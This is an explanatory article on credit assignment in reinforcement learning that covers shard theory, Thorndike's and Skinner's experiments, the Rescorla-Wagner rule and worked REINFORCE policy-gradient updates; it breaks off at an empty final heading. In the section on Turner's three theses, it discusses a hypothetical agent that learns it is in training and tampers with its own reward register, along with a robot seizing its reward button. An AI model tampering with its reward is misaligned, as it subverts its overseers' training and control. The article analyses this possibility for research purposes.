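# How reinforcement shapes what a learning system comes to value: the credit assignment account

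## What credit assignment is, and the claim that reward builds values

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the consequences of its actions instead of from correct answers. The program tries something and receives a number, called the reward, and a training procedure uses that number to change the program slightly. Credit assignment is the part of the procedure that determines what to change. Since 2022, some researchers in AI alignment (the study of how to get AI systems to pursue what people intend) have argued that credit assignment also explains where a learner's values come from, in machines and perhaps in people. The best-known version of this argument is shard theory, developed by Alex Turner and Quintin Pope.

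### The setting

The learner is the *agent*, and everything it interacts with is its *environment*. At each step the agent observes something about its situation, takes an *action*, and may receive a *reward*, which is a single number. A program that steers a robot arm might get 1 when a cup lands upright on a shelf and 0 at every other step. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines a policy as a function from a situation to a probability for each available action. An *episode* is one run from a starting point to an end, such as one game of chess. The *return* from a given moment is the sum of the rewards from then until the episode ends, usually with each reward multiplied by a *discount factor* for every step of delay. If the discount factor is 0.9, a reward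 of 1 that arrives three steps from now adds 0.9³, or about 0.73, to the return.

In most current systems the policy is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training repeats a loop, often millions of times. The agent acts for a while, then the algorithm works out how well things went and adjusts the weights slightly, making some actions a little more likely in similar situations and others a little less likely. In the basic set-up the network's only input is the situation, so it never receives the reward, which affects it only through the changes to its weights.

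### Which moment, and which part

The outcome alone does not determine where the algorithm should apply the nudges. Minsky (1961) named this the credit assignment problem in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*. A program that plays chess or checkers learns at the end whether it won, but each win involves a vast number of internal decisions. Minsky argued that giving each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit works only if the decisions are largely independent of one another, and that machines whose decisions are that independent are weak problem solvers.

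Tavakoli's *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning* divides the problem into two distinct subproblems. Temporal credit assignment is the problem of working out which moment deserves the credit. Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate it with a small maze in which the agent picks one of two actions at every step, but only the first choice determines whether it will reach the reward. A learner that receives only a reward of 1 at the end has no direct way of knowing that the later choices didn't matter.

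Structural credit assignment asks which internal part of the learner deserves the credit for an action. Minsky's example was a program by R. M. Friedberg that tried to learn to write other programs. It generated 64 instructions at random, ran them, and after each success made the same instructions more likely to appear again in the same positions. The machine solved some extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky attributed the failure to credit assignment, because a program depends on groups of instructions working together, and Friedberg's scheme credited each instruction separately.

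In a neural network, the gradient is the usual tool for the structural half of credit assignment. It measures how much a small change in each weight would alter the probability of the action just taken. Weights that contributed more to the action therefore change more. Turner and Pope base their claim about values on this fact.

### Reward as an update

In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argued that most people in the field misunderstand what reward does. The standard definitions make this mistake easy. Pignatelli and colleagues write that the agent's goal is to learn a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards, and textbook definitions are similar. This is a fine description of what the training algorithm searches for. Turner objects that people also attribute the goal to the agent that training produces, and so expect a capable trained agent to want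 reward.

His alternative starts with how credit assignment works. Someone goes out for pizza with friends after work and takes a bite. The taste triggers a reward signal in the brain, and credit assignment makes the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite more likely in similar situations: that it will be fun to see these friends, that the shop is nearby, that a hungry person should eat the slice in front of them. None of these thoughts is about reward, so the person leaves slightly more inclined to seek out friends and pizza, but no more inclined to seek reward itself. If the person had chosen the shop by thinking "this will set off my reward circuitry", credit assignment would have strengthened that thought too.

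Turner proposed calling reward a "cognition-updater" to avoid the word's pleasant associations. Suppose a trainer presses a button each time a robot drops a piece of trash into a can. Something like a trash detector joined to a grasping movement was presumably active in the network at those moments, and each press strengthens that pairing. Later the robot learns enough about the world to know about the button. It could seize the button and press it, but Turner sees no reason why it would. Pressing would only rewrite its own network, and nothing that now drives its choices developed by leading it to press the button. Reward strengthens whatever was steering the choice when the reward came, though Turner soon loosened this claim because an update can also create tendencies that were not there before.

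Pope makes the same distinction for language models. Training reduced the error OpenAI's GPT-4 made in predicting text, but in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope denied that reducing this error was GPT-4's goal. He said that any goals it might have are products of training, and that finding them requires examining the trained system.

Pope and Turner extended the idea to people in *The shard theory of human values*. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, where Turner was then a postdoc, summarised the theory in a notice with the same title (2022). Pope and Turner argue that human values are *shards*, influences on decision-making that were formed by past reinforcement and become active in particular contexts. In CHAI's example, a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward centre responds, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such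 as the decision to meet up or to tell a joke. After enough of these events, the person feels a lasting pull towards friendship.

On the AXRP podcast, Pope split "value" into two parts. The first is a bias in which plans come to mind at all. People asked how to get someone's mother out of a burning building think of a fire crew carrying her out, not of an explosion that throws her body clear, though that would also get her out. The second is the ability to compare two plans and prefer one. Reinforcement could shape both, so a value in this sense need not be an explicit goal stored in the head.

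### The baby and the juice pouch

Pope and Turner's central example is a baby who comes to want juice. It rests on three assumptions about the brain. First, the regions that do most of the learning begin with little built-in behaviour. Pope grants that the genome lays out their structure, but thinks this structure carries little information about what to do. Second, these regions learn all the time by predicting the next sensory input. Third, a few simple inborn circuits issue reward, in this case for sugar on the tongue.

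The sugar circuit responds to a chemical and doesn't represent juice, pouches or anything else in the room. At first the baby moves almost at random, apart from a few reflexes, but eventually one of these movements brings a pouch to the mouth. When sugar touches the tongue, the circuit triggers reward.

Credit assignment now has to identify what was responsible for the reward, and the brain's method may be crude. David Udell (2022), in the overview *Shard Theory*, tells the same story with a lollipop and suggests that the brain might strengthen whatever was running over the last thirty seconds, minus whatever was running just before that. This rule would strengthen the useful computation, which amounts to "if a bright patch of this kind is within reach, grab it and bring it to the mouth", but also anything that happened to coincide with it, such as a kick of the leg. Over many repetitions,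 kicking gains no steady strength because it comes before sugar only by accident. Grabbing reliably comes before sugar and gains strength each time, though at this stage it is still only a reflex.

The reflex is useless when the pouch is behind the baby or across the room. But turning round or crawling sometimes brings the pouch within reach, where the reflex works, and credit assignment then strengthens the turning and crawling along with the reflex. Meanwhile, predictive learning has been building a model of the world in which things persist when out of sight, and that model includes the concept of juice. This concept predicts where sugar will come from far better than a patch of colour does, so decisions that draw on it succeed more often and their links to it grow stronger.

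Once the child can foresee the results of its actions, the same influence begins to work on plans. A plan gains support only if the world model expects it to end in drinking juice. At this point, Pope and Turner say that the child wants juice. The child was using the concept of juice each time the reward arrived. It had no concept of its own reward circuit, so credit assignment could not strengthen thoughts about that circuit. Years later the child may learn that the circuit exists and that certain drugs activate it. The juice shard does not support a plan to take those drugs, since the plan does not end in juice.

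This account is plausible, but it is not an experimental result, and its weak point is credit assignment. Adults get better at recognizing which of their past actions were mistakes, sometimes long afterwards and without any new reward or punishment. An inborn circuit that cannot represent the person's concepts should not improve in this way, and Udell admits that shard theory has no good explanation for it. *Shard theory is it true for humans*, a 2024 post, raises a related objection from psychology and neuroscience, that top-down influences in the brain may make the learning of values less local, and so less tied to the context of each reward, than Pope and Turner suppose.

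### Three theses under one title

Turner's title covers three different theses, and people often take evidence for one of them as evidence for the rest.

**Reward is not by definition the agent's goal.** Reward enters a rule that changes the network's weights, and what the changed network pursues has to be found out separately. To illustrate this, Leon Lang (2023), in *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, suggests replacing the reward function with one that never gives reward. With some algorithms, the weights then stop changing and the agent keeps behaving as it did before.

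Mathematicians have proved that some reinforcement learning algorithms converge to the policy with the highest return, but the proofs require conditions such as trying every action in every state repeatedly. A robot that explored like that in the real world would soon destroy itself. People don't explore like that either. For example, they don't travel to the far side of the world to try a drug just because it would be hugely rewarding. Even when a proof applies, it establishes what the agent does in the environment it covers but doesn't explain why.

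**A reward function works as a reinforcement schedule, not as a statement of preferences.** The schedule pairs states of the world with reinforcement. Engineers already treat reward this way when they reward a robot for each step towards a door. They do this to reinforce walking, not because they want the robot to be halfway to the door. Lang compares reward to a chisel, which does not have to look like the statue. If this is right, a designer should worry less about whether the reward function would be safe to maximise and more about what each reward will strengthen.

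Lang takes no position on that advice, but he cites a counterargument from Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher. Hubinger argues that even if no agent ever reaches the maximum reward, a reward function that describes what people want should hold up better as systems grow more capable and optimize harder for whatever it measures.

**Trained systems will not mainly pursue reward.** This is a forecast, and it could be wrong even if the other two theses are right. Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both. The mechanics of credit assignment don't rule out training such an agent. Lang agrees that the details of training determine what an agent ends up doing, but he still sketches how one could come to tamper with its own reward. In his example, the designers give the agent a strong bonus for exploring. The agent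 learns that it is in training and that a register somewhere holds its reward, grows curious about what would happen if the number went up, and is capable enough to try. Lang concedes that many things would have to happen together, but he finds each of them reasonable. Turner expects capable agents to care somewhat about reward, but less than about other things.

### What the account predicts

Lang doubts that the definition of a shard yields many surprising, falsifiable predictions for agents trained by policy gradients, the family of algorithms that raise the probability of actions that did better than expected. Udell is more hopeful and thinks that some tests could begin at once. The definition on its own does predict little. The added claim, that reward strengthens what was steering the choice, predicts rather more:

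1. *Values attach to what the learner was representing when it got the reward.* Take two agents with identical reward histories, one of which found its target by colour and the other by position. They should come to value different things, and the difference should show as soon as colour and position come apart. An agent that has no representation of some feature cannot come to value it.

2. *Values are strongest in contexts like those of past reinforcement.* Udell's example is the drinker who carefully stays away from the bar and gives way once a drink is in sight. A learned want should fade in unfamiliar settings, even where acting on it would pay just as well.

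3. *The order of learning matters.* The same rewards in a different sequence should leave different values, because the values that form early affect which rewards come later. Udell describes a student who turns down a top law school for fear that it would feed an egoistic streak. Similarly, a robot that bumps into its reward button early in training may get hooked on it, while a robot that already cares about trash and can foresee the effect should leave the button alone. If training simply drove every agent towards maximal reward, these differences would wash out given enough time.

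4. *Caring about reward itself is a secondary outcome, unless thoughts of reward were already guiding action.* The exception may be a large one for language models, which have read a great deal about reward before anyone gives them any; Turner acknowledged in 2025 that he had missed this.

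## The law of effect and operant conditioning

The idea that reward strengthens whatever led to it is much older than neural networks. The psychologist Edward Thorndike tested it on cats in the 1890s, and the law of effect he drew from the results anticipates much of what Turner argued in 2022. Later psychologists found that the law oversimplifies how animals assign credit, and their corrections matter for shard theory too.

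### Thorndike's puzzle boxes

Thorndike published the experiments in June 1898 as a monograph, *Animal Intelligence*, and reprinted them in 1911 in a book of the same name. Most writing on animal minds at the time relied on anecdotes about clever pets, and he wanted experiments that others could repeat. He shut a hungry cat in a box about 20 inches long and 12 high, left food in sight outside, and timed the escape. Each box had its own release mechanism. In box A, the cat could pull back the bolt by clawing or biting a wire loop at the front. Other boxes had a button, a lever or a platform.

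Most of the cats squeezed at every gap, clawed and bit at the bars, and paid little attention to the food. Eventually a claw caught the loop and the door fell open. Over repeated trials, the useless movements dropped away. One cat took 160 seconds to escape from box A on its first trial, then 30, 90 and 60 on the next three, and from the seventeenth trial on it never needed more than ten seconds. Thorndike wrote that the pleasure of success gradually "stamped in" the impulse that had led to it, while the other impulses died out. The act didn't have to be a sensible way to open a door. For one box, Thorndike opened the door whenever the cat licked itself, and cats soon learned to lick themselves right after he put them in.

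The 1911 book also contains the law of effect. Thorndike held that when an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those "accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction to the animal" become, other things being equal, more firmly connected with that situation, so they are more likely to recur when the situation does. Under the law, discomfort weakens the connection, though Thorndike later gave up the idea that punishment simply mirrors reward.

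According to the law, satisfaction strengthens the bond between a situation and a response, but is not itself part of that bond. A cat that has escaped is more inclined to claw at the loop when it next sees the inside of that box, but the law does not imply that the cat has a stronger wish for satisfaction. Thorndike wrote that relief from a difficulty acts "only as a premium to the connection whereby it was relieved". The psychologist Eliot Hearst summarises the view as holding that the animals came to feel like making a particular response in a particular situation, without coming to expect anything.

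Thorndike had some evidence for this. He repeatedly put cats into a box from which they could escape to eat fish, to see whether they would start going in by themselves. Three cats entered through the door each time, and they began walking in unprompted after 18, 26 and 37 trials. He dropped three others in through a hole in the top. These cats had the same chance to connect being in the box with the fish that followed, but after 50, 60 and 75 trials none had gone in on its own. They had never made the movement of going in, so the fish could not strengthen it. Six cats is a small sample, and Thorndike did not conclude that animals have no ideas or memories. He thought a direct bond between what the cat sensed and its impulse to act was enough to produce the behaviour.

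Thorndike's position differs slightly from Turner's. Thorndike defined a satisfying state as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain or keep, so by his definition, what rewards an animal is largely what it already seeks. The reward that a training program computes is a number with no such tie to what the network seeks.

The phrase "other things being equal" also covers several conditions. One is that satisfaction must come soon after the response. Thorndike expected a cat to learn quickly to turn a button that opened the door after one second, but almost certainly never to learn it if the door took 500 seconds to open. Another is attention. A cat that happens to push the button round with its nose while clawing at a gap learns less from its escape than one that was attending to its nose. Finally, some responses connect more readily than others with a given situation,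 though Thorndike found this harder to illustrate. The attention condition is closest to shard theory, because it makes credit depend on what was happening inside the animal as well as on its visible behavior.

### Schedules, shaping and superstition

B. F. Skinner turned the law into a laboratory method, operant conditioning. An operant is behaviour, such as pressing a lever, that acts on the environment and is not triggered by any particular stimulus. A reinforcer is any consequence that makes an operant more frequent. Skinner defined both terms by what an observer can count, and did not use Thorndike's notion of satisfaction.

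A trainer cannot reinforce an act that the animal never performs. Skinner's solution was shaping. To get a pigeon to peck a disc on the wall, the trainer first feeds it for turning towards the disc, then only for approaching it, and finally only for pecking it. Engineers do something similar when they reward a robot for each step towards a door.

A reinforcement schedule is the rule that determines which responses earn a reinforcer. On a fixed-interval schedule, food follows the first response made after a set time has passed since the last food. On a variable-interval schedule, the time varies around an average. On a ratio schedule, reinforcement depends on the number of responses instead. A slot machine, for example, uses a variable-ratio schedule, paying out after an unpredictable number of plays. Pigeons on a fixed-interval schedule tend to pause after eating, while variable-ratio schedules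 produce fast, steady responding. Predicting what an animal will do therefore requires knowing the schedule as well as the reward. Turner makes this point about reward functions.

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), Skinner fed hungry pigeons at regular intervals, whatever they were doing. A clock swung a food hopper into reach for five seconds, typically every 15 seconds. Six of the eight birds developed rituals so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One bird turned anticlockwise two or three times between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung the head and body like a pendulum.

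Skinner explained the behavior as an accident. A bird happens to be doing something when the food arrives, so it becomes a little more likely to do it again. If the next food comes soon enough, the bird will probably be repeating the act, which strengthens it further. The baby's accidental kicks give way to grabbing because grabbing reliably brings sugar, but in Skinner's cage no act brings the food, so no act displaces the accidental one. The habit can be very persistent. One bird learned to hop from its right foot to its left, and after Skinner turned off the clock it hopped more than 10,000 times before it more or less stopped.

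Skinner's account implies that pigeons credit a reward to whatever they did just before it. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, tested this by repeating his procedure with much more detailed records. Four of their pigeons were fed on a timer, either every 12 seconds or at varying intervals that averaged 8 seconds, while an observer logged what each bird did between feedings. Soon after eating, the birds circled, flapped or pecked at the floor. These "interim activities" differed from bird to bird and rarely coincided with food, so accidental reinforcement could not easily explain them. Later in the interval, each bird began a "terminal response" that usually continued until the food arrived. All four birds eventually settled on the same one, pecking at the wall that held the feeder.

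The strongest evidence against Skinner's account is the way the pecking developed. In the early sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the feeder opening. Food followed this act more often than any other, so Skinner's mechanism should have strengthened it. Instead, it stopped abruptly and pecking replaced it. One bird switched between the seventh and eighth sessions, though it had not pecked in any earlier session. Pigeons peck at food, and these birds seem to have started responding to the time when food was due as they respond to food itself. Staddon and Simmelhag also cited an experiment by Williams and Williams (1969), in which pigeons kept pecking a disc that lit up shortly before food, even though each peck cancelled the food.

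Timberlake and Lucas (1985) named accidental reinforcement and this second idea, stimulus substitution, as the two predominant explanations of the pigeons' rituals. Staddon and Simmelhag doubted that substitution covers every case, because another researcher had got pigeons to peck a lit disc when the reward was a reduction in electric shock, and pecking is not an obvious response to shock. They proposed that reinforcement works like natural selection. One set of principles determines which behaviours a situation brings out, and reinforcement then eliminates most of them.

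Skinner never withdrew his observation. In a passage from *Upon Further Reflection*, reproduced by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, he reported that he had repeated the experiment many times, often as a lecture demonstration, and had always gotten a ritual of unpredictable form. He and his critics may partly have been watching different behavior, because Staddon and Simmelhag found the interim activities more striking than the terminal response, especially early in training. But Skinner's account does not explain well why the birds stopped putting their heads in the feeder, even though they had been doing so just before the food came. Reward seems to work on a repertoire the animal already has, and an act needs more than to come just before the food in order to survive.

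### Learning without reward

Edward Tolman had a different objection, that Thorndike and his successors were wrong about what animals learn. According to the review *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, stimulus-response theorists often compared the brain to a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing movements, with practice strengthening the connections. Tolman thought a rat in a maze learns something more like a map, along with expectations about what it will find where.

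*Tell me why*, a paper on episodic memory, summarises Tolman's best-known evidence, a 1930 experiment with Charles Honzik. Three groups of hungry rats ran through a maze day after day. The first group always found food at the end and got steadily faster. The second never found any and improved only a little. The third found food only from the eleventh day on, and then caught up with the first group and even ran faster. Apparently these rats had been learning the maze all along but had lacked a reason to hurry through it. Tolman called this latent learning. He thought reward mainly affects performance, meaning what the animal does with what it knows.

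The rats that never found food still improved slightly, which *Tell me why* attributes to the small reward of getting out of the maze. The rats in the third group presumably got that reward too during their ten days without food, so people go too far when they describe the experiment as proof that learning needs no reinforcement. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and listed their persistent errors, including the claims that this proof is unequivocal and that behaviourist theories could not account for the results. The effect itself looks fairly robust. According to *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, a modelling paper, it appeared even in mazes whose doors kept rats from retracing their steps, although how rats explore beforehand strongly affects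 how they learn once reward arrives.

Tolman's stronger claim, that rats use their maps to find short cuts they have never travelled, has less support. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis of 46 attempts to replicate his demonstration, found that only a few reproduced the original effect. The broader case for maps also rests on other evidence. Later researchers tested for expectations more directly by making the food worthless after training and seeing whether the animal still worked for it.

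Latent learning is a problem for the view that reward builds everything an animal knows. It is less of a problem for shard theory, because Pope and Turner hold that the world model comes from predictive learning, which needs no reward. They would expect roughly the results Tolman got with rats.

### Which cue gets the credit

In the late 1960s, Leon Kamin showed that animals can learn almost nothing about a cue even when it repeatedly comes before an outcome. He played a noise to rats before giving them a shock, until they feared the noise. Then he turned on a light together with the noise, before the same shock. When he later presented the light alone, the rats showed little fear. Other rats, trained only with the noise and light together, feared the light strongly. Both groups had experienced the light followed by shock equally often, so the difference came from the first group's earlier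 learning about the noise, which had blocked learning about the light. When Kamin made the shock stronger at the moment he added the light, the rats did learn to fear it, and he concluded that an animal learns about a cue only if the outcome surprises it.

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this idea into an equation in 1972. Each cue has an associative strength V, the degree to which it predicts the outcome. After every trial, the strength of each cue that was present changes by

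ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

where λ is the highest strength that the outcome can support, ΣV is the combined strength of all the cues present, and α and β are learning rates that depend on the cue and on the outcome. The term in brackets is the prediction error. As *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning* puts the central idea, strength changes in proportion to how wrong the current prediction was.

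Suppose that λ is 1 and that αβ is 0.2 for both cues. The noise on its own gains 0.2 on the first trial and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 on the second, and its strength reaches about 0.97 after 16 trials. When the light is then added, the error is only about 0.03, so the light gains about 0.006 on its first trial and reaches only 0.014 after eight. If the rat has had no earlier training with the noise, the error starts at 1. The light then gains 0.2 on the first trial and reaches 0.49 after eight, as does the noise. The light ends up about 35 times stronger without the earlier training, even though it comes before the same number of identical shocks in both cases.

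The Rescorla-Wagner rule describes how cues come to predict outcomes, not how animals choose actions, so it doesn't carry over directly to values. It does suggest one way the order of learning could matter, as Udell expects. If a child already fully predicts a reward from one thing, a second that reliably accompanies it may gain very little credit, however often the two appear together.

Even when an outcome is surprising, an animal doesn't give equal credit to everything that came before it. In 1966, John Garcia and Robert Koelling let rats drink flavoured water from a spout that set off a flash of light and a click whenever the rat licked it. Some of the rats then became ill, from X-rays or a poison, while others received an electric shock. The experimenters later tested the flavour separately from the light and click. Rats that had been ill avoided the flavour but readily drank plain water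 when it came with the light and click. Rats that had received shocks did the opposite. All the rats had met the same cues, so the kind of harm that followed determined which cues they learned to avoid. Garcia and his colleagues also found that rats learn to avoid a taste when the illness comes an hour or more later, whereas Thorndike had thought that a shock ten or twenty seconds after an act would have little or no effect.

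Thorndike's vague third condition, that some things connect more readily than others, is important and somewhat awkward for shard theory's assumption that the brain's learning regions begin with little built-in behaviour. A link between taste and nausea could be part of the structure that Pope says the genome lays out. But the more such biases there are, the less anyone can predict an animal's values from its reinforcement history alone. Staddon and Simmelhag's results with pigeons support the same conclusion.

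### What reinforcement learning took from psychology

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (second edition, 2018), trace one of the field's main roots to the law of effect. They describe Thorndike's law as *selectional*, because the learner tries alternatives and picks among them by their consequences, and *associative*, because the learner ties its choices to particular situations. Reinforcement learning has both features, whereas natural selection is only selectional and supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labelled with the correct answer, is only associative. Sutton and Barto also present temporal-difference learning, their best-known contribution, as an extension of the Rescorla-Wagner rule from whole trials to the moments within a trial. Neuroscientists later used temporal-difference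 learning to explain the firing of dopamine neurons.

A policy closely resembles Thorndike's stimulus-response bonds, since reward adjusts how strongly a situation leads to each response. Considering only its inputs and outputs, a policy network is a very large collection of these bonds.

Shard theory combines Thorndike's idea of strengthening by reward with Tolman's idea that the learner has a model of the world. In Thorndike's account, reward strengthens a bond between a sense-impression and an impulse. Pope and Turner think that reward can also strengthen a computation inside the learner, between the situation and the response, and that this computation can refer to objects in the learner's world model once the learner has one. Thorndike's account covers the baby's grabbing reflex, but not the later want for juice, which can favour plans whose movements no one has ever rewarded.

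When a practised movement stops working, a learner that has only bonds should be stuck, while one that wants juice should look for another way to get it. Three of Thorndike's cats behaved like the first kind, in that they never walked into a box that they had only ever entered through the roof. Behavioural experiments can tell the two kinds apart, but they give only indirect evidence of what a given reward strengthened inside the animal. In an artificial network, researchers can inspect the change that the training algorithm makes to every weight.

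## How a policy-gradient update changes a network

A short formula gives the change that a reward makes to each weight. Williams (1992) derived it for neural networks in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* and named the resulting family of algorithms REINFORCE. The main methods for training language models with reinforcement learning still build on this formula.

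### From expected return to an update

Suppose the agent sees a situation s, picks one action a, and receives a return R(a). The policy network has weights θ, and π(a|s) is the probability it gives to each action. Training aims to raise the expected return J, which is the average return weighted by how likely each action is:

J = Σ π(a|s) R(a)

The gradient of J, written ∇J, measures how much J would change if each weight moved slightly. Only the probabilities depend on the weights, so

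∇J = Σ R(a) ∇π(a|s)

A learner can't use this directly, because the sum needs the return of every possible action and the agent has taken only one. The log-derivative trick gets round the problem. The gradient of a logarithm is ∇log π = ∇π/π, so ∇π can be replaced by π ∇log π:

∇J = Σ π(a|s) R(a) ∇log π(a|s)

Each term now has the action's own probability in front of it, which makes the sum an average over the actions the agent actually takes. An agent can estimate an average by sampling. It acts once, observes the return, and changes its weights by

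Δθ = α R ∇log π(a|s)

where α is the learning rate. The last factor is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make the chosen action more probable. A single update may well point the wrong way, but Williams proved that, if all the weights share one learning rate, the average update is exactly α times the gradient of expected reward.

The derivation also works for whole episodes. An episode's probability is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for what follows them. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on the weights. The learner therefore doesn't need a model of the environment. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues proved the general result, the policy gradient theorem, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with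 Function Approximation*. Changing the policy also changes which situations the agent gets into, usually in ways the learner can't calculate, but the theorem shows that the gradient contains no term for this effect.

The crudest version weights every action in an episode by the total return. Stanford University's *Policy Gradients*, a set of lecture slides from 2026, illustrates the drawback with a simulated robot whose reward is its forward speed. In one attempt, the robot takes a large step backwards and then a small one forwards. The total is negative, so the update discourages both steps. An action can't affect rewards that came before it, so the usual remedy is to count only the rewards from that action onwards.

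### Reward as a multiplier

The reward is not an input to the policy and enters this formula only as a multiplier. It does not affect ∇log π, which depends only on the situation, the weights and the action taken. Williams called ∇log π the eligibility and pointed out that a network can add it up as an episode runs, with one running total per weight, before any reward arrives. Multiplying by the reward then changes the size of the update and can reverse its direction, but cannot turn it in any other direction.

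This is what Turner's phrase "cognition-updater" means in REINFORCE. Suppose two trainers each give a robot a reward of 1 after the same grasp, one because she wants the trash picked up and the other because he pressed the button by accident. The robot's weights change in exactly the same way. The policy can learn about the reward only if its observations include that information, for example if the reward counter is in its camera's view.

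Over many updates, the pattern of rewards determines which changes add up and which cancel out. But Williams's theorem covers only the average direction of change and doesn't guarantee that the agent will end up with the highest possible return. He conjectured that REINFORCE algorithms usually settle at a local maximum, a policy that no small change would improve, with some chance of getting stuck somewhere worse.

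### A choice between two actions

A network often gives each action a score and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. If A and B are the only actions and both have a score of 0, each has a probability of 0.5. The eligibility for the score of the action taken is 1 minus that action's probability. For every other action's score, it is the negative of that action's probability.

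Suppose the agent takes A and earns 1, and the learning rate is 1. A's score rises by 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5 and B's falls by 0.5. A's probability is now e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^−0.5), or 0.731.

If the agent takes A again and earns another 1, A's score rises by 0.269 and its probability reaches 0.823. If the agent takes B instead and earns 1, B's score rises by 0.731 and its probability goes from 0.269 to 0.613. The same reward raises an action's score more when the action was less likely. Sutton and colleagues explain that this corrects for the policy sampling likely actions more often.

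### The baseline

If rewards are never negative, the rule so far never makes the action just taken less likely, however poor it was. The standard solution is to subtract a baseline b, usually an estimate of the return to be expected:

Δθ = α (R − b) ∇log π(a|s)

The difference R − b is an estimate of the action's advantage. Starting again from scores of 0, with A as the action taken, the possible results are:

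| Reward for A | Baseline | Multiplier | New scores (A, B) | New probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.731 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25, −0.25 | 0.622 |
| 0 | none | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25, 0.25 | 0.378 |

Subtracting a baseline b from every return doesn't change what the agent is being trained to do, because the average update stays the same as long as b doesn't depend on which action the agent picks. The probabilities of all the actions add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so their gradients add up to zero, and subtracting b takes b × 0 off the average.

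The baseline changes how much the updates vary from sample to sample. Suppose A always earns 1 and B always earns 2, and both still have a probability of 0.5. Without a baseline, taking A lowers B's score by 0.5, even though B is the better action, and taking B raises it by 1, for an average gain of 0.25. With a baseline of 1.5, the average gain is the same, but B's score rises by 0.25 whichever action the agent takes.

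Without a baseline, chance can leave a learner stuck on the worse action. Williams described this in a learner with two actions and rewards that are always positive. Its action probabilities follow a random walk that favours the better action but sometimes ends at the worse one. Any baseline between the two rewards prevents this. *Policy-gradient methods*, a set of McGill University slides that reproduces draft pages of Sutton and Barto's textbook, includes a test with ten actions whose average rewards lie near 4. The learner did significantly worse without a baseline than with one.

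Stanford's slides give another robot example, in which four attempts all earn a positive reward: the robot falls forwards, stumbles forwards, walks, and runs. The plain rule encourages all four, including the fall. Subtracting the average reward from each attempt's reward makes the update discourage the worst attempts.

The baseline also makes it harder to infer an agent's values from its reward function. The difference between an action's return and the baseline determines how much the update strengthens or weakens that action, much like the prediction error in the Rescorla-Wagner rule. If the baseline follows the robot's average return, falling forwards may gain strength early in training, when most attempts are worse, and lose it later for the same reward. An action that always earns what the baseline predicts stops changing the network. Predicting what an agent will come to value therefore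 requires knowing the baseline each reward was compared with at the time. In many systems, a learned critic provides that baseline.

### Following the signal into the weights

For a single output unit that either fires or doesn't, Williams's rule for the weight w on one incoming connection is

Δw = α (R − b)(y − p) x

where x is the activity arriving through the connection, p is the probability that the unit fires, and y is 1 if it fired and 0 if it didn't.

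Suppose the unit makes a robot grasp. It has one connection from a trash detector, with activity 1, and one from a wall detector, with activity 0. Both weights are 0, so the robot grasps with probability 0.5. It grasps and receives a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 1 and no baseline, the update increases the trash connection's weight by 0.5 and leaves the wall connection's weight at 0. The robot now grasps with probability 0.622 when it sees trash, and still with probability 0.5 when it sees only a wall. The reward carried no information about trash. It strengthened the response to trash because the trash detector was active when the robot grasped, just as reward in Thorndike's account strengthens the bond between a situation and the response made in it.

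In a simple example from an online University of Queensland textbook, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor 11 cells long, with a reward of −1 at the left end and +1 at the right. Its policy has two weights, one for each of the agent's coordinates. After 100 episodes, the policy strongly favours moving right. The corridor is only one cell high, so the second coordinate is always 0 and its weight never changes. The first weight multiplies the agent's position, counted from the left, so the learned preference for going right is weakest near the left end, where a wrong step matters most. The rewards would be the same for any other network, but this one could only learn "go right" as a tendency that grows with position.

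Most networks have hidden layers between input and output. Backpropagation calculates the changes to their connections by applying the chain rule backwards from the output. Each connection changes by the product of the learning rate, the multiplier R − b, the activity at its input end, and the effect of its output end on the log-probability of the chosen action.

Suppose the robot's trash detector adds up signals from camera pixels. At the first rewarded grasp, the detector's connection to the grasping unit is still 0, so the detector has no influence on the action and the connections from the pixels don't change. At the second rewarded grasp, that connection is 0.5 and the probability of grasping is 0.622. The signal at the grasping unit is 1 − 0.622 = 0.378, and 0.378 × 0.5 = 0.189 reaches the detector. A connection from a bright pixel with activity 1 grows by 0.189, and one from a dark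 pixel with activity 0 stays the same.

Reward has now changed what the robot detects as well as how it responds. To that extent, the arithmetic supports Pope and Turner's claim about computations inside the learner. But it applies to individual weights, and in a large network each weight contributes to many features, so it doesn't show which internal features the update strengthens.

Williams also studied networks without backpropagation, in which every unit behaves partly at random and receives the same reward. Each unit in effect correlates its own random variation with the reward and ignores how it is connected to the others. On average, the updates still follow the gradient. Udell guesses that reward in the brain strengthens whatever was running recently, which looks more like this scheme than like backpropagation.

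### What the agent never tries

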